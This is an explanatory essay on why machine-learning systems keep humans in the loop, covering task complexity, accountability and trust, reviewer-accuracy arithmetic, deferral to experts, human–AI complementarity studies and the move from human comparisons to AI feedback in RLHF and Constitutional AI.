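# Why keep humans in the loop of machine-learning systems: task complexity, accountability and trust

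## What a human in the loop does, and the three reasons given for having one

A human in the loop is a person whose input is required before a machine-learning model trains further or its output takes effect. Machine learning fits a computer program to examples, so that it picks up patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) traces the idea of the loop to an older field, the study of supervisory control, in which a computer runs a process, such as flying an aircraft on autopilot, while human operators adjust its instructions from time to time, read its reports and handle exceptions.

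Machine-learning researchers use "human in the loop" for a wide range of jobs, including paid image labelling, while lawyers tend to use it more narrowly. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the human in the loop as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision", but calls this definition problematic because people shape algorithmic systems in many other ways. Designers, regulators and users mostly give three reasons for wanting such a person: the task is too complicated for the machine alone, someone must answer for the result, and people need to trust the system.

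### Where a person can stand

Michigan automated the detection of unemployment benefit fraud with a system called MIDAS. According to Crootof and colleagues, MIDAS flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, charged the people who did not reply and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. Where a person had reviewed the finding, the rate was lower but still high, at 44%. After a class-action lawsuit, the state committed itself to involving a person in every determination of fraud. The difference between the two error rates is not a reliable measure of what reviewers contribute, because nobody assigned claims to them at random and the reviewed claims may have differed from the rest.

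Now suppose that an agency trains a model to do the same work. People can enter at several points.

The earliest human task is labelling. Officers mark old claims as honest or fraudulent, and the model trains on these labels, including the mistaken ones. In *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2023) classify human-in-the-loop methods by who controls the learning process. In active learning, the system keeps control by selecting the claims for which the model's predictions are least certain. An officer labels those claims, and the model resumes training with the new labels. In interactive machine learning, the user corrects the model in shorter, more frequent cycles. Rahwan points out that anyone who marks an email as spam does something similar, usually without thinking of it as work.

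People can also compare outputs during training. If the agency's system drafts letters telling claimants why they are under suspicion, a developer can show an officer two drafts, ask which is better and train the model on many such answers.

Once the model is in use, an officer may check each flagged claim before the agency acts on it. This officer is a reviewer, who can accept, change or reject the model's output. A decision that departs from the model's recommendation is called an override. Reviewers are known to be prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. An officer with a long queue and a model that is usually right will be tempted to approve its output without checking it properly.

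A human on the loop watches a running system and can step in, but no action needs their approval. In the benefits agency, that might be a manager who sees the daily count of accusations double and suspends the model. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) separate monitoring from intervening, and point out that intervening takes both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to change it. They also distinguish layers of oversight by what the overseer looks at. Real-time overseers deal with single outputs, developers at the systemic layer look for drift across many cases and may retrain the model, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties.

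Appeals come last, and the official who hears one is strictly speaking outside the loop, because the accusation has already taken effect and would have stood without that official. Appeals still matter a good deal for accountability, because for many claimants the appeal is the first time anyone looks at their circumstances.

An agency does not need to fill all these positions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, advises matching oversight to risk, with formal and fail-safe procedures where automated decisions threaten people's rights and lighter ones elsewhere. But each position limits what a person can do. Someone who labels data cannot help a particular claimant, and someone who hears appeals can act only after a wrong accusation has been made.

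### The task is too complicated for the machine

Technical surveys give the fullest account of the complexity reason. In *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, Wang, Guo and Chen (2022) observe that machines cannot fully handle a large range of computing tasks, and argue that human and machine abilities complement each other. They list five obstacles that people can help with: dirty or incomplete data, records scattered over incompatible databases, too few labels, the difficulty of finding distinguishing features in a small dataset, and a lack of trust and transparency. The fourth obstacle arises when a model has only a few pictures from which to distinguish two species of woodpecker, because it learns details that happen to differ in that small sample. Telling a cat from a dog is easy because labelled pictures are plentiful. Wang and colleagues describe one remedy, an online game in which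 players uncover small circles of a bird picture. Developers learn from the players' choices which parts of the bird matter.

*A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model does not have to infer from data what a person already knows, and that this helps most where data are sparse, as in clinical diagnosis. The survey collects results from dozens of studies. In one, on recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras, a standard precision score rose from about 46% to 72%. In another, on merging knowledge bases, the gain was from 84.3% to 86.6%. These figures show that human input can help a lot or a little, but they can't be used to estimate the usual gain, since researchers publish the methods that worked and the tasks have little in common.

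This form of the argument can also go out of date. A list of what machines could not do in 2021 or 2022 is weak evidence of what a later machine cannot do. If the reason for keeping a human in the loop is the machine's limits, that reason has to be checked again each time the machine improves.

A second, stronger version of this reason is that a reviewer may have information about the case that the model lacks. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The estimate is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and the patient's doctor knows why. In the benefits agency, the missing fact might be that a claimant didn't answer the questionnaire because she was in hospital. A better model with the same inputs would still lack that information. Someone has to phone and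 ask, or else give the model the missing fact.

### Someone must answer for the result

Rahwan gives the human in the loop two functions. The first is to spot and correct misbehaviour, which is the complexity reason again. The second is to be accountable if an autonomous system harms people. This gives the public some assurance that somebody will bear the consequences, and it gives those who expect to bear them an incentive to limit mistakes. The accountable people may be close to the action, like drone operators, or far from it, like the programmers who spend years developing a self-driving car. Rahwan finds it hard to think of an alternative to human accountability until there is a way to punish algorithms.

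The accountability argument combines two claims. The first is that somebody will bear the consequences of mistakes, by paying, apologising or losing a job. The second is that there will therefore be fewer mistakes, which holds only if that person can do something about them. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people responsibility for harm without the means to prevent it. An officer who has thirty seconds for each claim and no access to the evidence has plenty of incentive to avoid mistakes but no means of doing so. Legislators have still adopted the argument, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

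Rahwan also argues that one accountable person cannot settle every question. A pilot who monitors an autopilot serves a goal that everyone on board shares. In fraud detection, however, the agency must decide how many honest claimants it is willing to accuse for each fraudster it catches. Taxpayers and claimants may disagree about that, and the officer who reviews the cases has to apply whatever the agency decides. For systems with broad social effects, Rahwan therefore proposes a "society in the loop", in which the people affected negotiate the trade-offs and check that the system keeps to them.

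### People need to trust the system

Trust is the vaguest of the three reasons. Lubars and Tan (2019) defined it more precisely than most in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*. They asked what tasks people would hand over to a machine and proposed four factors behind the choice: motivation (whether a person enjoys or values doing the task), difficulty, risk, and trust in the machine. They divided trust into three parts: belief that the machine can do the task reliably, belief that it will act in the person's interests, and the need to understand its reasons. They included accountability under risk.

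The researchers then wrote descriptions of 100 tasks, from cleaning the house to diagnosing cancer, and collected 1,000 responses through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Half the responses concerned tasks that respondents would do themselves, and half concerned tasks they would ask someone else to do. Each respondent rated one task on difficulty, risk and trust, and those considering a task they would do themselves also rated motivation. They then chose a level of delegation from 1 (human only) to 4 (machine only). At level 2, which the paper calls "machine in the loop", the human leads and the machine assists. At level 3, the only level called "human in the loop", the machine leads and asks the human for suggestions or confirmation.

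Level 2 was the most popular choice, and none of the 100 tasks had an average closer to full automation than to level 3. Trust correlated more strongly with willingness to delegate than any other factor did. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation for belief in the machine's ability was 0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for tasks done by others. For belief that the machine shares one's interests, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.52. The wish for an explanation had no significant correlation with willingness to delegate.

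Accountability also had no significant link with people's willingness to delegate a task, after correction for the number of comparisons. Respondents still seemed to care who answers for mistakes. For the eleven professional tasks that Lubars and Tan print as case studies, average agreement that "someone needs to be held accountable" ranged from 3.8 to 4.4 out of 5. If almost everyone wants accountability for almost all such tasks, it cannot explain much of why people delegate one and keep another.

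The survey shows that people who distrust a machine want a human to keep more of the work. Designers and regulators who cite trust as a reason for having a human in the loop rely on the converse, that adding a human makes people trust the system more. The survey did not test this, because no respondent saw both a system with a human and one without. The choices were hypothetical, each task had about five respondents per version, and respondents agreed with one another only slightly. The ratings of machine ability also date from 2019 and may look very different now.

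### What practitioners say

All three reasons appear in *Whither AutoML?* (Xin, Wu and colleagues, 2021), an interview study of people who build models. AutoML, short for automated machine learning, is software that tries many kinds of model and many settings and keeps the best. Between October 2019 and March 2020, the researchers interviewed sixteen people who had used such tools at work, in fields from credit scoring to brain imaging, for about an hour each. These people were in the loop as developers who influenced how a model was made, rather than as reviewers of its decisions on, for example, benefit claims.

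On complexity, an engineer at a social network said, "When the task gets too complicated, Auto-ML breaks down". The engineer used the tool to see what performance to expect, then tried to beat it by hand. Another interviewee described leakage, which happens when the training data contain information that reveals the answer. In the benefits example, this might be a form that officers fill in only after they have found fraud. A model trained with that form would do very well in testing but be useless on new claims. This interviewee's tool detected leakage only when the revealing information matched the answer almost perfectly, so a person had to look for other cases.

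Six of the sixteen reported going back to manual development for high-stakes projects because they were accountable for the model and had to justify how it worked and why they had chosen it. One of them, who worked on recognising brand logos, said that without hands-on experience you could not "put your signature on the models". The same person gave the tool full marks for transparency, since every design it tried could be inspected, but still distrusted it because none of the designs made sense. Xin and colleagues conclude from such accounts that people come to trust a model by working on it, and that seeing inside it is not enough.

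Some of the testimony points the other way. A biomedical researcher said the tool had found models that outperformed the conventional choices and that she would never have tried herself. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021) interviewed 29 people in companies, only eight of them active users, for *Fits and Starts*, a second study of the same kind of software. They found a steady tension between the speed automation offers and the time oversight takes. They also cite an experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues that fits badly with the idea that involvement builds trust. People who gave feedback to a model became less confident in it, even when their feedback had made it more accurate.

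Xin and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their sample. Nine of the sixteen interviewees came through personal connections, fourteen were men, and each talked mainly about a single project. The tools of the time handled only classification (sorting things into categories) and regression (predicting numbers). More importantly here, nobody measured whether the hand-built models were better, or whether the person who signed for a model ever had to answer for it. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners hold these reasons, and of why they do, but sixteen interviews are not enough to support the paper's conclusion that complete automation is infeasible.

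### What would have to be true

The complexity reason needs the person and the machine together to get better results than the machine alone. If *H*, *M* and *T* are the shares of claims that the officers, the model and the team get right, this means *T* > *M*. This condition is easy to confuse with augmentation and synergy. Augmentation means that the team does better than the human alone (*T* > *H*), and synergy means that it does better than both the human alone and the machine alone (*T* > *H* and *T* > *M*).

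Suppose the model alone gets 90% of claims right, the officers alone 80%, and the team of both 85%. A study that compared only the team with the officers would report a success, even though the officers make the model's results worse. If instead the model gets 80% right and the officers 90%, the officers do improve on the model, but the agency would get better results from the officers alone. An experiment without a machine-only arm therefore cannot support the complexity reason, however large a gain it reports.

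A stricter screen catches more fraud but also accuses more honest people, so the agency has to weigh missed fraud against false accusations before it can say that one arrangement is better than another. For people who help in training, the corresponding comparison is between a model trained with their input and one trained without it, at a similar cost.

The accountability reason contains two claims. The first is that an identifiable person can answer for the outcome, which requires that the person had the authority, information and time to decide otherwise. The second, which does not follow from the first, is that having such a person improves decisions, or else improves redress, so that a wrongly accused claimant gets an explanation and her money back.

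A similar distinction applies to trust. People may accept a system more readily when a person is involved, whether or not they are right to. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability. If an officer approves whatever the model proposes, and claimants accept the outcome because an officer signed it, acceptance has increased but reliability has not. That may satisfy someone who only wants the complaints to stop, but it doesn't justify having the officer.

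Some reasons for keeping a person in the loop do not depend on better results. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human in the loop, and several have little to do with accuracy, including protecting the dignity of the people affected, slowing decisions down and preserving jobs. Part of the accountability reason also belongs here, since a claimant may be owed someone who answers to her even if this prevents no future mistake. A person can also believe that an accusation of fraud should come from a human being who has considered the case, while granting that the model makes fewer mistakes. Gaube and colleagues propose measuring effective oversight by fewer and less severe harms, but this would miss most of what such a person cares about unless the indignity itself counted as a harm.

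Error rates cannot refute this kind of belief, but they can show how many wrong accusations or missed frauds result from acting on it. Evidence can also show whether claimants get what the belief demands. An officer who signs after a few seconds has not considered the case, so a claimant with a right to human judgment has not received it, even if the decision is correct.

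## Theory: when adding a person makes results better

A person and a machine together can get more cases right than the machine alone, depending mostly on why the machine makes mistakes and whether the person makes the same ones.

### Four meanings of "too complex"

People who call a task too complex to automate may mean that the machine lacks the skill. The benefits agency's model might misread handwritten payslips that any officer can read. More training data often fixes this, but not always. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of models that can withhold a prediction, point out that too simple a type of model keeps making mistakes however many examples it trains on. A more flexible type may do better, but it needs more computing and data.

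They may also mean that nobody can write down the goal. The agency wants to catch fraud without hounding people who made an honest mistake on a form, but it may be unable to define the difference in advance. An officer can decide case by case. However, nobody can score those decisions until somebody decides what counts as a right answer, so the formulas below do not cover this meaning.

The case may also be unlike anything in the training data. After a factory closes, for example, the agency may receive a kind of claim it has never seen before. Hendrickx and colleagues note that unfamiliar inputs can also come from broken sensors or from deliberate attempts to mislead the model. An officer may handle a strange claim better than the model does, but not necessarily, since the claim may be new to the officer too.

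Finally, the person may have information that the machine lacks, like the officer who phones and learns that the claimant was in hospital. An honest claim and a fraudulent one can look identical in the agency's data, and no number of extra training examples will separate them.

### When review helps

Suppose that the machine gets a share *a* of cases right. A reviewer checks every output, corrects a share *c* of the machine's errors and spoils a share *f* of its correct outputs by overriding them. The team then gets two groups of cases right: the correct outputs that the reviewer leaves alone, and the errors that the reviewer corrects. Its accuracy is

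*T* = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review beats the machine alone if *T* > *a*, which means that the reviewer corrects more cases than he or she spoils: (1 − *a*)*c* > *af*. Rearranged, the condition is

*f*/*c* < (1 − *a*)/*a*

The right-hand side is the number of errors the machine makes per correct output. It falls from 1/9 at 90% accuracy to 1/99 at 99%.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of errors and spoils 3% of correct outputs. In 1,000 claims, a machine that is 90% accurate makes 100 errors. The reviewer corrects 40 of them and spoils 27 of the 900 correct outputs, so accuracy rises to 91.3%. If the agency then buys a model that is 99% accurate, it makes only 10 errors. The same reviewer, working just as carefully, corrects 4 of them and spoils about 30 correct outputs, so accuracy falls to about 96.4%. This reviewer lowers accuracy once the machine is more than about 93% accurate.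 To improve on the better model while still correcting 40% of its errors, the reviewer would have to spoil no more than 4 in every 1,000 correct outputs.

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring in terms of signal detection, a standard way of measuring how well people pick out a signal from noise. Here *c* corresponds to the hit rate and *f* to the false-alarm rate. A more suspicious reviewer tends to raise both, so telling reviewers to be more critical may make results worse.

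*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) illustrates this with an experiment on AI reviewers. A language model reviewing its own answers caught a larger share of errors than any other reviewer tested, but it also rejected 35% of the answers that were already correct, and accuracy did not rise significantly. A reviewer from a different family of models caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review. Self-review would have done more damage, but in 15 of its 18 false rejections the model returned the same correct answer. Human reviewers may have quite different rates, but their effect on accuracy also depends on how many errors they fix and how many correct answers they spoil.

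The formula also treats *c* and *f* as fixed, but they may change with the machine. In the model in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), the best amount of checking rises as errors become more common. The paper tested this on an AI reviewer that looked up figures in company accounts. The reviewer checked more when told that the error rate was higher, but in almost every review it checked either everything or nothing, switching close to the point where checking became worthwhile. If people behave similarly, a very accurate machine will get a reviewer who checks nothing, so *c* and *f* will both be zero and the agency will pay for a review that has no effect on the results.

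Review can also change the behaviour of the party being reviewed. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, studied the reverse arrangement, in which a camera system overrules tennis umpires. Within a match, umpires shifted their calls to avoid the kind of error that the system had already overturned. An estimate of the value of review could therefore be wrong if it assumed that the umpires' behaviour stayed fixed. The same problem could arise with a model that retrains on its reviewers' overrides.

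### The price of review

At 90% accuracy, the reviewer in the example adds 13 correct decisions per 1,000 claims, or one for every 77 reviews. If each review takes five minutes, one extra correct decision requires more than six hours of work.

Errors also differ in how much harm they do. Let *B* be the benefit of correcting an error, *D* the damage from spoiling a correct output, and *k* the cost of one review. Review is then worth having if

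(1 − *a*)*cB* > *afD* + *k*

Suppose the officer reviews only the claims that the model flags as fraudulent, and 99% of the flags are right. With the same *c* and *f* as before, the officer spares 4 honest claimants in every 1,000 flags but lets about 30 fraudsters go, so accuracy falls. Ignoring the cost of the officer's time, the review is still worthwhile if the agency thinks a false accusation is more than about 7.4 times as bad as a missed fraud. An agency that thinks it is ten times as bad should therefore want the review if the officer's time is cheap enough.

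Spending on better reviewers could matter as much as spending on a better detector, at least in one simulation of payment errors in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. The simulation, in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), assumed that an AI flags suspect cases, that a fifth of the flags are false, and that failed corrections still use up review time. When reviewers corrected only 60% of the real errors flagged to them, instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions could reach the target by reviewing flagged cases alone. The number was also 17 when the reviewers' rate stayed at 80% and the AI's detection rate was lowered to 60%.

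### Handing over only the hard cases

Under deferral, the machine hands some cases to a person and decides the rest itself. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) set out the best rule for rejecting cases, or leaving them undecided, and the general relation between how many cases a machine rejects and how many errors it makes.

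Chow's rule comes from comparing the average penalty for answering with the penalty for handing a case over. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *d* for a handover. If the machine's most probable answer has probability *p*, the average penalty for giving it is 1 − *p*, so the machine should hand the case over when 1 − *p* is greater than *d*. With *d* = 0.2, as in an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the machine answers only when its most probable answer has a probability above 80%.

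*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the machine's probability estimates contain errors. Unfamiliar cases are a particular worry, because a model can give a wrong answer with high confidence when a claim is unlike any in its training data. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that addresses this by comparing each new case with the training data and stopping unusual ones before the model answers.

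Chow's rule also applies the same penalty to every handover, as if the person were equally good at every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a skin-cancer detection model that does badly on melanomas without pigment. Chow's rule would send those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues therefore trained the model on the results of the whole system, including what the person decides after a handover, and called this learning to defer. They proved that the older method is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same on every example. The difference also matters for fairness, since a model that hands uncertain cases to a biased judge exposes those cases to the judge's bias.

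Mozannar and Sontag (2020) stated in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, when all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to hand a case to the expert if the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right about it. The machine has to estimate this from its own data, although the expert may rely on facts that those data do not contain. It can learn to do so from a sample of the expert's past decisions. If consulting the expert takes time or money, the expert's chance of being right has to exceed the machine's by at least enough to make up for it.

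They also showed why it can be a mistake to build the most accurate model first and add deferral afterwards. Suppose officers judge employees' claims perfectly, most claims come from employees, and the model is too simple to fit both employees and the self-employed. A model trained on everyone may do badly on both groups. The agency would be better served by a model that learns only the claims of the self-employed and leaves employees' claims to the officers, even though its average accuracy over all claims might be low.

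### A worked example

Suppose a machine gets 99% of 800 easy cases right and 54% of 200 hard ones, for a total of 792 + 108 = 900 correct, or 90%. A person gets 80% right on easy and hard cases alike. If the machine keeps the easy cases and the person takes the hard ones, they get 792 + 160 = 952 right, or 95.2%, even though the person is less accurate than the machine on average.

The gain depends on how well the machine identifies hard cases. If it hands over 200 cases at random, only about 40 of them will be hard, and the team gets 88%, less than the machine alone. For the team to match the machine alone, at least 85 of the 200 must be hard.

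The benefit depends just as much on the person being good at the hard cases. Suppose the person still averages 80%, but scores 87.5% on easy cases and 50% on hard ones, because the cases that confuse the machine also confuse people. Handing over the hard cases then gives an overall accuracy of 89.2%.

| Who decides | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Machine decides everything | 900 |
| Person decides everything | 800 |
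| Person takes the 200 hard cases | 952 |
| Person takes 200 cases, half of them hard | 907 |
| Person takes 200 cases at random | 880 |
| Person takes the 200 hard cases but gets only half of them right | 892 |

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) applied this kind of calculation to real photographs of the eye, which doctors and an algorithm had graded for damage from diabetes. The doctors' error rate was about 5.5% and the algorithm's about 4%. Dividing the photographs between them lowered the rate to about 3.5%, partly because each photograph the algorithm graded alone freed a doctor to give a second opinion on a harder one. The calculation used existing grades, so it does not show how doctors would behave if they received only hard cases. The algorithm's errors were unevenly spread, with none on roughly 40% of the photographs, so even a planner who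 considered a machine's error far worse than a doctor's could have automated those, provided that the algorithm could identify them beforehand.

### Shared errors

The overlap between people's and machines' mistakes therefore matters as much as the number of mistakes. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven. A statistical model then combined the answers in pairs, weighing each by its confidence. After accounting for the true category, it estimated that the correlation between confidence scores was about 0.4 for a person and a machine, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two machines. A person and a machine together thus provide more independent evidence about a picture than two people or two machines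 do.

But Steyvers and colleagues found that a person and a machine together beat two people or two machines only within a fairly narrow range, where the person and the machine were about equally accurate. They calculated that the range would be wider, but still limited, if the errors of person and machine were entirely unrelated. Beating two machines is harder than beating one, but it is a fair test for an agency that could spend the officer's salary on a second model. The results also describe the best use of both sets of answers, because software combined them and no participant saw the machine's answers.

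The software could weigh the answers well because it had pictures with known categories to learn from. A person who receives advice from a new model often has no such examples. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, asked when such a person can be certain of doing better with the advice than without it. If the two sets of errors are unrelated or tend in opposite directions, the person only needs to know that the AI's forecasts track the truth to some minimum degree. A small adjustment is then certain to improve the person's forecasts on average. If the errors tend in the same direction, the more they overlap, the better the AI or the worse the person must be for the guarantee to hold. On forecasting and social-science questions, they found that the errors of people and language models did tend in the same direction. Instructing the models to look for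 what others might have missed reduced the overlap but did not reliably remove it.

Combining judgments can make results worse even when each party reports how sure it is. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) considered parties whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that what they call 70% likely turns out to be true 70% of the time. They proved that any fixed rule for combining such probabilities into yes-or-no decisions will sometimes do worse than the worst party alone, unless it practically always follows the same party. This covers averaging, majority vote and trusting whoever is more confident.

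For example, suppose an officer is 95% sure about each of 100 claims and is right about 95 of them. The machine agrees with the officer on exactly those 95 and disagrees on the other five. The officer's confidence is perfectly calibrated, but every override is a mistake. The theorem's one safe exception is a party that overrides only when it is certain and is never wrong when certain. Otherwise, the parties need independent errors or records of who was right when they disagreed.

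### How much a good user could gain

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares human–AI teams by two standards, augmentation and synergy. Augmentation (*T* > *H*) is easy to reach when the machine is better than the person. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, the person can follow the machine every time, but then accuracy is no reason to have the person there. Always following the machine cannot produce synergy, which many papers call complementarity.

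*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) sets an upper limit on how much a person and a model can gain by working together. The gain is measured from the score of the better party alone. The limit is the score of an ideal chooser who sees the case and both recommendations, knows how likely each is to be right, and picks one. In the worked example, the better party alone scores 90%, and an ideal chooser who can tell only whether a case is easy or hard scores 95.2%. A real team that scored 92% would have achieved synergy but captured less than half of the available gain.

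Guo and colleagues then split the shortfall into the points people lose by following the machine too often or too seldom and the points they lose by following it in the wrong cases. Many studies mix the two up by counting every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. They found that participants followed the AI too often but lost little by it. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the machine less would have helped these participants little, because they needed to know on which questions it was likely to fail. In another experiment, by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even someone choosing ideally between its answers and theirs would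 have gained almost nothing from consulting them.

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) express the benefit of AI advice as the value of its new information minus the loss from misusing it. New information can be very valuable. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If their errors are independent, flags from both raise the chance to 83.1%.

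People can mistakenly treat two opinions as independent when both rest on the same X-ray. An ideal user would allow for the overlap and never do worse for seeing the AI's advice, but a user who counts the shared evidence twice can do worse with the AI than without it. In the model of Amin and colleagues, the effect of improving the AI depends on how much of its information the person already has. With little overlap, the assisted person is the best choice at first, and the AI alone is best later. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse before a stronger one improves them. With high overlap, the assisted person is never the best choice. In all three cases, the AI alone is eventually best if people do not get better at using it.

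### What has to be measured

The theory does not give the value of *a*, *c* or *f* for any real system, and these values cannot be calculated from the share of outputs that reviewers override, which is the easiest figure to collect. The reviewer who raised accuracy from 90% to 91.3% overrode 6.7% of outputs. A reviewer who overrode the same share and was right every time would have raised accuracy to 96.7%, and one who was wrong every time would have lowered it to 83.3%. To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to find the right answers independently of the machine and the reviewer, including for cases where the two agreed. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a property of results on a particular set of cases, which nobody can confirm until the right answers are known.

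Comparing averages is not enough to show whether the person contributes anything new. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a way to estimate how much information human decisions contain that the model has not used. If the estimate is close to zero, a better screen layout or more training in when to trust the model won't produce synergy. The agency would do better to give its officers time to phone claimants.

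## Experiments on training: where human feedback is needed and where it has been replaced

If task complexity is a reason to keep humans in the loop, a model trained with people's input should do better than one trained without it at a similar cost. For some goals, nobody could test this at first, because there was no way to train the model without people. A programmer can write down the score of a video game, but not what makes a letter to a benefit claimant clear and fair. People who can't define a good letter can often tell which of two is better, and researchers found a way to train models on these judgments.

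### From comparisons to a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error. The model acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts so that actions with high rewards become more likely. This can take thousands of hours of practice, far more than a person could score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a second model, the reward model, to predict people's judgments, and used its predictions as the reward.

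In this method, the learner practises while the reward model scores everything it does. Meanwhile, the software occasionally shows a person two clips of that practice, each a second or two long, and the person picks the better one, declares a tie or passes. As answers come in, the reward model adjusts to fit all of those given so far, and the learner carries on with the updated scores.

To fit the reward model, the researchers needed a formula that turns scores into predicted choices. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the total rewards that the reward model gives to the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

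*P* = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

where exp is the exponential function. Only the difference between the two totals matters. If they are equal, *P* is 50%. If the first clip is one point ahead, *P* is about 73%, and if it is three points ahead, about 95%. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Each comparison then carries a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. When the model scores the first clip one point higher, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose that clip and 1.31 if the person chose the other. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the sum of these penalties.

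People also make mistakes. Under the plain formula, a single wrong choice between two clips scored ten points apart would incur a penalty of about 10, which could distort the scores of many similar clips. Christiano and colleagues assumed instead that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of any choice never falls below 5% and the penalty for one comparison never exceeds 3.

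### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat, from about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time. People can recognise a backflip, though it is hard to see how anyone would write a formula for one. The result is only a demonstration, since the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the outcome by watching it.

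Firmer evidence came from tasks with a known score, which was hidden from the learner. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched training on the true score. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In one, Qbert, the learner never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

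For these tasks, Christiano and colleagues could also replace the person with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. The program's answers were usually a little more useful than people's. On the robotics tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except on one task where they were more useful and the instructions to the raters contained a helpful hint. People also did better than the program in Enduro, a driving game in which a beginner rarely overtakes anyone by chance. The human raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the learner did better than one trained in the same way on the game's own score.

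So when a program can compute the goal, its feedback is usually at least as good as a person's, and cheaper. The case for human feedback in 2017 was strongest where nobody could write the goal down, which is one of the four meanings of "too complex" set out earlier.

The timing of the feedback also mattered. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the learner in Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. The reward model had been trained only on early play and captured only part of what counted as playing well. People had to keep providing comparisons as the learner improved.

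Active learning tries to choose the most useful questions to ask people. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of people's answers, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks the learner did worse than with randomly chosen pairs, and the researchers called this disagreement a crude measure of uncertainty.

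Human labels were already cheap in these experiments. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the learner did. Making 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while computing cost about $25. Comparing two medical answers or two long programs takes an expert much longer than comparing two clips of a robot.

### Replacing the human judge with an AI

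Developers later trained chatbots in much the same way, by having people compare pairs of answers, and called the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an alternative that soon followed, in which an AI model makes the comparisons. The reward model in the formula is then fitted to the AI's choices, in the hope that they resemble people's.

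Constitutional AI, an influential method that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022, replaces some human feedback with feedback from an AI. People write a list of principles, for example that an answer should not help anyone commit a crime. In the first stage, a model answers questions, criticises each answer against one of the principles and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, an AI compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and the developers train a reward model on these comparisons. Bai and colleagues used AI comparisons only to make the model less harmful, and still relied on human comparisons to make it helpful.

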